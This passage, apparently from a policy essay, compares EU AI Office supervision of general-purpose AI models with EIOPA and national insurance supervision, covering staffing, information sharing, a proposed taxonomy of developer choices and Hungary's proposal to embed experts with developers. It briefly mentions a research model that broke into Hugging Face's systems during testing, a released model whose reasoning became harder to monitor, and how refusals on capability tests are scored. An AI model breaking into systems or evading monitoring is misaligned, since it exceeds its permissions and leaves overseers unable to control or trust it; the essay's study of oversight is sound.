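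Delay by the AI Office also does more harm than delay by an insurance supervisor. If the supervisor takes a year to act, there is a 0.5% chance that the 1-in-200-year flood happens during that year, and the insurer would still have €390 million to pay for it. The developer's safeguards fail from the first day. By 6 December, the AI Office had been corresponding with providers for 15 weeks, starting with its first requests. If users prompted the invented model for 100 dangerous answers a week, 90 would get through over those 15 weeks, rather than the 15 that the Model Report predicts. A company releasing models at Google's autumn pace would also have released eight or nine new models.

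The AI Office could shorten the wait by asking for a temporary restriction along with the missing test. The hypothetical developer might agree to answer biology questions only for vetted laboratories until it had tested both safeguards together. The developer would lose some sales for a few weeks, and the AI Office would not have to prove anything first.

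## National insurance supervisors with EIOPA, and the AI Office alone

The supervisor that questioned the flood insurer's correlation assumption didn't have to consult anyone else. In a group with insurers in several countries, each company has its own national supervisor, and EIOPA tries to keep their supervision consistent. An AI developer deals with the AI Office wherever in the EU it sells its model.

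### One group with several supervisors

Suppose the flood insurer and its holding company are both Austrian. The valley continues into Slovakia, where the sister company that insures shops and factories has its head office. The group's reinsurer is still outside the EU.

Under Guideline 16 of EIOPA's ORSA guidelines, the holding company sends the group ORSA report to the group supervisor, here the Austrian authority. The sister company sends its own ORSA report to the Slovak authority, which remains responsible for supervising it. The two authorities meet in a college of supervisors, a permanent forum for authorities that supervise parts of the same group. According to Better Regulation's *Article 357 Information to be exchanged on a systematic basis*, members of a college routinely exchange information such as each insurer's solvency and financial condition report, unless they agree that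 the college doesn't need it.

That may not be enough for the Slovak supervisor. Suppose the sister company has own funds of €140 million against a need of €130 million, and writes in its ORSA that its parent will provide €30 million after a major flood. A 1-in-200-year flood would cost the sister company only €50 million, but in the group ORSA the same flood costs €250 million, most of it at the flood insurer and the reinsurer. All three companies might ask the parent for money in the same month. A supervisor who had read the group report would ask whether the parent could still provide the €30 million.

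EIOPA's 2015 guidelines on exchanging information in supervisory colleges have no provision on sharing the group ORSA report. On 20 April 2026, EIOPA (2026) announced a revision that adds one, with strict confidentiality safeguards and no new reporting requirements. The revision applies from 30 January 2027, according to EIOPA's *Final Report on revised Guidelines on the exchange of information* (2026).

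The draft of this provision, in EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on the proposal for revised Guidelines on exchange of information* (2025), was rather cautious. In the paper's introduction, supervisors "should" exchange the report systematically, but in the guideline itself they "may agree" to do so if they consider it relevant. The draft suggests sharing the report for groups with, for example, significant business abroad, complex business models or complex risk transfers. The invented group is small, but its Slovak business and internal reinsurance would give the Slovak supervisor a good argument for seeing the report. Under the draft wording, that supervisor would still need the others to agree.

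### How EIOPA aligns the supervisors

EIOPA doesn't supervise insurers from day to day. National supervisors can reject its guidelines, but only openly. Each authority has two months after EIOPA issues the translations to confirm whether it complies or intends to comply, and must give reasons if it doesn't. If an authority doesn't answer, EIOPA reports it as non-compliant.

In colleges, EIOPA can ask the group supervisor to hold another meeting or add an item to the agenda. If the college holds a formal vote, EIOPA gives its opinion but doesn't vote. If the Austrian supervisor saw no need to discuss the flood, EIOPA could raise the subject but couldn't decide it.

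EIOPA's founding regulation also provides for peer reviews, in which a committee of EIOPA staff and national supervisors examines how different authorities carry out the same task. The committee might compare how ten authorities check flood assumptions in ORSAs. EIOPA publishes the findings and later checks whether the authorities have acted on them. If EIOPA suspects that an authority isn't applying EU law, it can investigate and recommend a remedy. If the authority ignores the recommendation, the Commission can issue a formal opinion.

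Other exercises compare insurers across countries. EIOPA's *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025) found that insurers had made significant progress in including climate risks in their ORSAs, but that important challenges remained. A comparison like this helps a national supervisor that has two insurers exposed to floods and can't easily tell whether their scenarios are mild by European standards.

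But EIOPA can't look at everything. In 2025 it took part in 33 of the 60 colleges and in three joint on-site inspections (EIOPA, 2026). Only three of its ten visits to national authorities that year concerned prudential supervision, which deals with solvency. At that pace, each of the roughly 30 national authorities could expect such a visit about once a decade. The heads of these authorities are also the voting members of EIOPA's main decision-making body, which may soften its criticism. EIOPA's reviews are still useful, mainly because its staff have seen how other countries handle the same problem.

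### One Model Report with a single reader

The invented developer sends the Model Report on its biology model only to the AI Office. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts the work to the AI Office. The Austrian authorities can't demand the Model Report or open their own investigation into whether the developer has assessed the model's risks properly.

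National authorities do supervise many of the products that companies build with these models. Suppose an Austrian firm uses the invented developer's model in software that ranks job applicants. The Austrian market surveillance authority, which checks products already on the market, can examine that software. If it can't finish because it can't get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help. It can also ask the Commission to use its powers over the model, but the Commission decides whether to do so. Providers also report serious incidents to national authorities where appropriate, so the Austrian authority may learn of an incident without ever reading why the developer thought the model was safe.

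Article 90 lets the scientific panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk although nobody has classified it that way. The panel has to give the facts and its reasons. The Commission informs the AI Board and may then use its powers over the developer.

The first ground could bring in expertise that the AI Office lacks. The second could help detect a developer that trains a very large model and never notifies the Commission. But Article 90 doesn't give the panel routine access to Model Reports, so its members may have to base their suspicions on public evidence. The Commission can also decide not to act on an alert.

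### How many people read the reports

Solvency II covered 2,816 insurers in 2019, or more than 90 on average for each of about 30 national authorities, though the numbers vary widely by country. Far fewer companies have AI models with systemic risk. Judging by the Code's signatories and the large developers that haven't signed it, 10 to 20 seems a reasonable estimate.

The figures for the AI Office's staff are harder to reconcile. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, cited a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, before its enforcement powers began in August. On 28 July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people. Three days later, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion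 of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the office was adding 38 people. These counts may refer to different units or overlap. The AI Office has about two specialists per provider if the lowest figure is right and there are 20 providers, or about eight if all 38 recruits joined the 40 in the safety unit and there are only 10 providers.

Two to eight people per company is more than insurance supervisors have, but AI developers also produce much more to read than insurers do. The invented developer wrote three versions of one Model Report in eight months. If 15 providers each did that for two models, the AI Office would receive 90 reports in eight months, or about one every two working days, in addition to incident reports.

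Testing takes even more time. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. If the AI Office assigned three people to each of the four named risks for that long, a full evaluation of one model would occupy 12 people for a month. A unit of 36 could evaluate three models at once, but it would have nobody left to read Model Reports. The Commission can hire outside experts to help with the testing, but its own staff would still have to judge the results.

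Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective and driven by complaints until then. The Commission seems prepared for that, since it has launched a confidential whistleblower tool for people in the industry. A good tip can save a small team months of work, but tips are a poor substitute for reading a company's report when its staff have noticed nothing wrong.

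### Expertise and comparison

The case for a single AI authority is strong. If the EU divided 40 specialists equally among its 27 member states, each country would get one or two. A country whose only specialist knew cybersecurity couldn't judge the invented developer's biology test. Each developer might also have to answer 27 sets of questions about the same model. National supervisors can work for insurance because much of the necessary knowledge is local. The Austrian supervisor, for example, knows Austrian building standards and courts. But a model that helps people make weapons does so in much the same way across the EU.

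A small central team has other weaknesses, though. Virkkunen wrote that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and the EU's cybersecurity agency also helps the Commission. It is unclear how well the office covers biology or manipulation. In October she said that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, and that proper testing needs highly qualified people, experience and time (InternetUA, *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту*, 2026).

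Developers want to hire the same people. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, told Axios that several people he was working with in the UK government had suddenly quit and moved to OpenAI (*Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, 2026). His example is from Britain, but a unit of 36 might have only two or three biologists, and losing one would matter a lot.

The AI Office has an advantage over any national insurance supervisor because it receives every Signatory's Model Report and can compare them without another authority's permission. However, the companies may be measuring different things, which would make comparison difficult. EIOPA's 2025 draft for colleges lists 23 indicators for supervisors to exchange, such as the solvency ratio and the share of investments in government bonds, and explains how to calculate them. The AI Office has no comparable list for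 Model Reports.

### A public taxonomy of developers' choices

Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) gives an example of the problem. When OpenAI tested the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, the model refused some tasks, and OpenAI counted those refusals as successes. This assumes the model could have done the tasks it refused.

The choice can change a result dramatically. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, completes 30, fails 20 and refuses 50.

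| How the developer counts refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| As successes | 80% |
| Left out of the total | 60% |
| As failures | 30% |

If a risk tier began at 50%, two developers could test the same model and place it in different tiers. OpenAI's method is the cautious one because it can only overstate what the model can do. Another company might choose the last method and describe it as a scoring rule in a technical appendix.

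Martino Lena proposes adding a public taxonomy to the Code at its next revision. The regulator would own this list of the points in a model's lifecycle where such choices arise. Developers would have to locate their decisions in the list and state the principles behind them. The AI Office could then see which positions are common and which companies are outliers. She considers fixed safety standards overly optimistic while the technology is changing so fast.

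Some of the choices go well beyond scoring. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI released Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard. With a taxonomy, the AI Office could look up every developer that had released a model that had become harder to monitor, and ask each what had replaced the lost protection.

This seems worth trying, and a first version could be short. Developers might fill it with boilerplate, as companies often do with standard forms, so the AI Office would have to ask for the effect of each choice as well as the reason for it. In the example above, developers would report all three scores. The taxonomy also wouldn't specify which choices are acceptable.

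### One authority inside the Commission

A single authority can treat all developers consistently, whereas 30 insurance supervisors need help to treat insurers consistently. But if the AI Office wrongly decides that a type of test is good enough, every developer can rely on the mistake. In a college of insurance supervisors, by contrast, the Slovak supervisor may object to a flood assumption that the Austrian supervisor has accepted.

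The AI Office is also exposed to politics. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission, so it isn't a separate agency. The Commission also negotiates trade agreements, tries to attract AI investment and deals with the largest developers' home governments. By contrast, Slovakia's insurance supervisor is its central bank, and Austria's is a separate authority.

McNeil noted that recent large antitrust fines on American technology companies had annoyed President Trump. If the Commission were considering a fine against OpenAI or Anthropic, it might worry about the American response, even if the AI Office's staff had a strong case. After a frightening incident, the Commission could instead feel pressure to look tough before it had tested the model.

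In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that she would invite the main frontier developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). The AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks earlier. The president of the institution that would have to fine these companies was therefore also asking for their cooperation, though such talks aren't improper and could make AI safer.

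National insurance supervisors also face political pressure, for example when a struggling insurer employs thousands of people in the capital. One of the better arguments for having EIOPA is that it has less reason to protect those jobs.

### Hungary's proposal

Hungary published an informal discussion paper in October 2026 proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST). According to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, this team of EU experts could take part while a company is still developing and testing a model, assess its risks, and if necessary slow or stop the development of a model it considered too risky. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, argued in Brussels on 1 December that voluntary commitments by developers weren't enough and that governments had to take up such initiatives.

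The proposal addresses a weakness, since a Model Report normally arrives only around release. Experts inside OpenAI could have seen the research model that broke into Hugging Face's systems while the company was still testing it. Unlike METR's staff, who work at Anthropic by agreement, they would also have an authority behind them.

The EU would need many more people for this. METR has six staff at Anthropic, and six at each of 15 developers would make 90, two and a half times the size Stan reported for the AI Office's evaluation unit. The power to stop development would also go further than Article 93, which lets the Commission restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. Most of the development takes place in the United States, whose government might well object to European officials halting it. The EU could threaten to close its market, but a company might accept losing that market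 if it wanted the model mainly for its own research.

A smaller version would be more realistic. The EU could ask for experts only at the few companies with the strongest models. These experts would have the right to see tests and report to the AI Office, but the power to stop a model would be left to later legislation. Other people should then assess the Model Report, for the same reason that actuaries who helped build a flood model can't review it independently.

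### Who could review the AI Office?

Several institutions can already check parts of the AI Office's work. A developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel or change it. Members of the European Parliament can ask questions, and the figures on the office's staff come from an answer to a question by the Polish member Piotr Müller. The member states have representatives on the AI Board, and the scientific panel can raise an alert. Article 112 of the Act requires an evaluation of the AI Office by August 2028, but the Commission carries it out itself.

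These checks work better against an AI Office that is too strict than against one that is too lenient. A company fined without justification has a strong reason to go to court. If the AI Office accepts a Model Report with a serious flaw, the developer won't complain, and outsiders generally can't, because they haven't read it. EIOPA can examine this kind of failure at a national supervisor, by asking why it accepted an ORSA that left out a major risk, but nobody has an equivalent task for the AI Office.

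The EU could check the AI Office's work by having a few members of the scientific panel reread a random sample of Model Reports each year, together with the office's questions about them, and publish a summary without commercial secrets. It probably doesn't need an agency of EIOPA's size to supervise one office. The panel members would only advise, so the Commission would keep its exclusive powers under Article 88. Because the Commission chooses the members, it would be better if they drew the sample and wrote the summary without its approval.

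Such a review could be small. Suppose the AI Office has received 90 reports and overlooked a serious flaw in nine of them. If reviewers read ten reports at random and recognise any such flaw in them, they have about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the nine. With 20 reports, the chance rises to about 90%.
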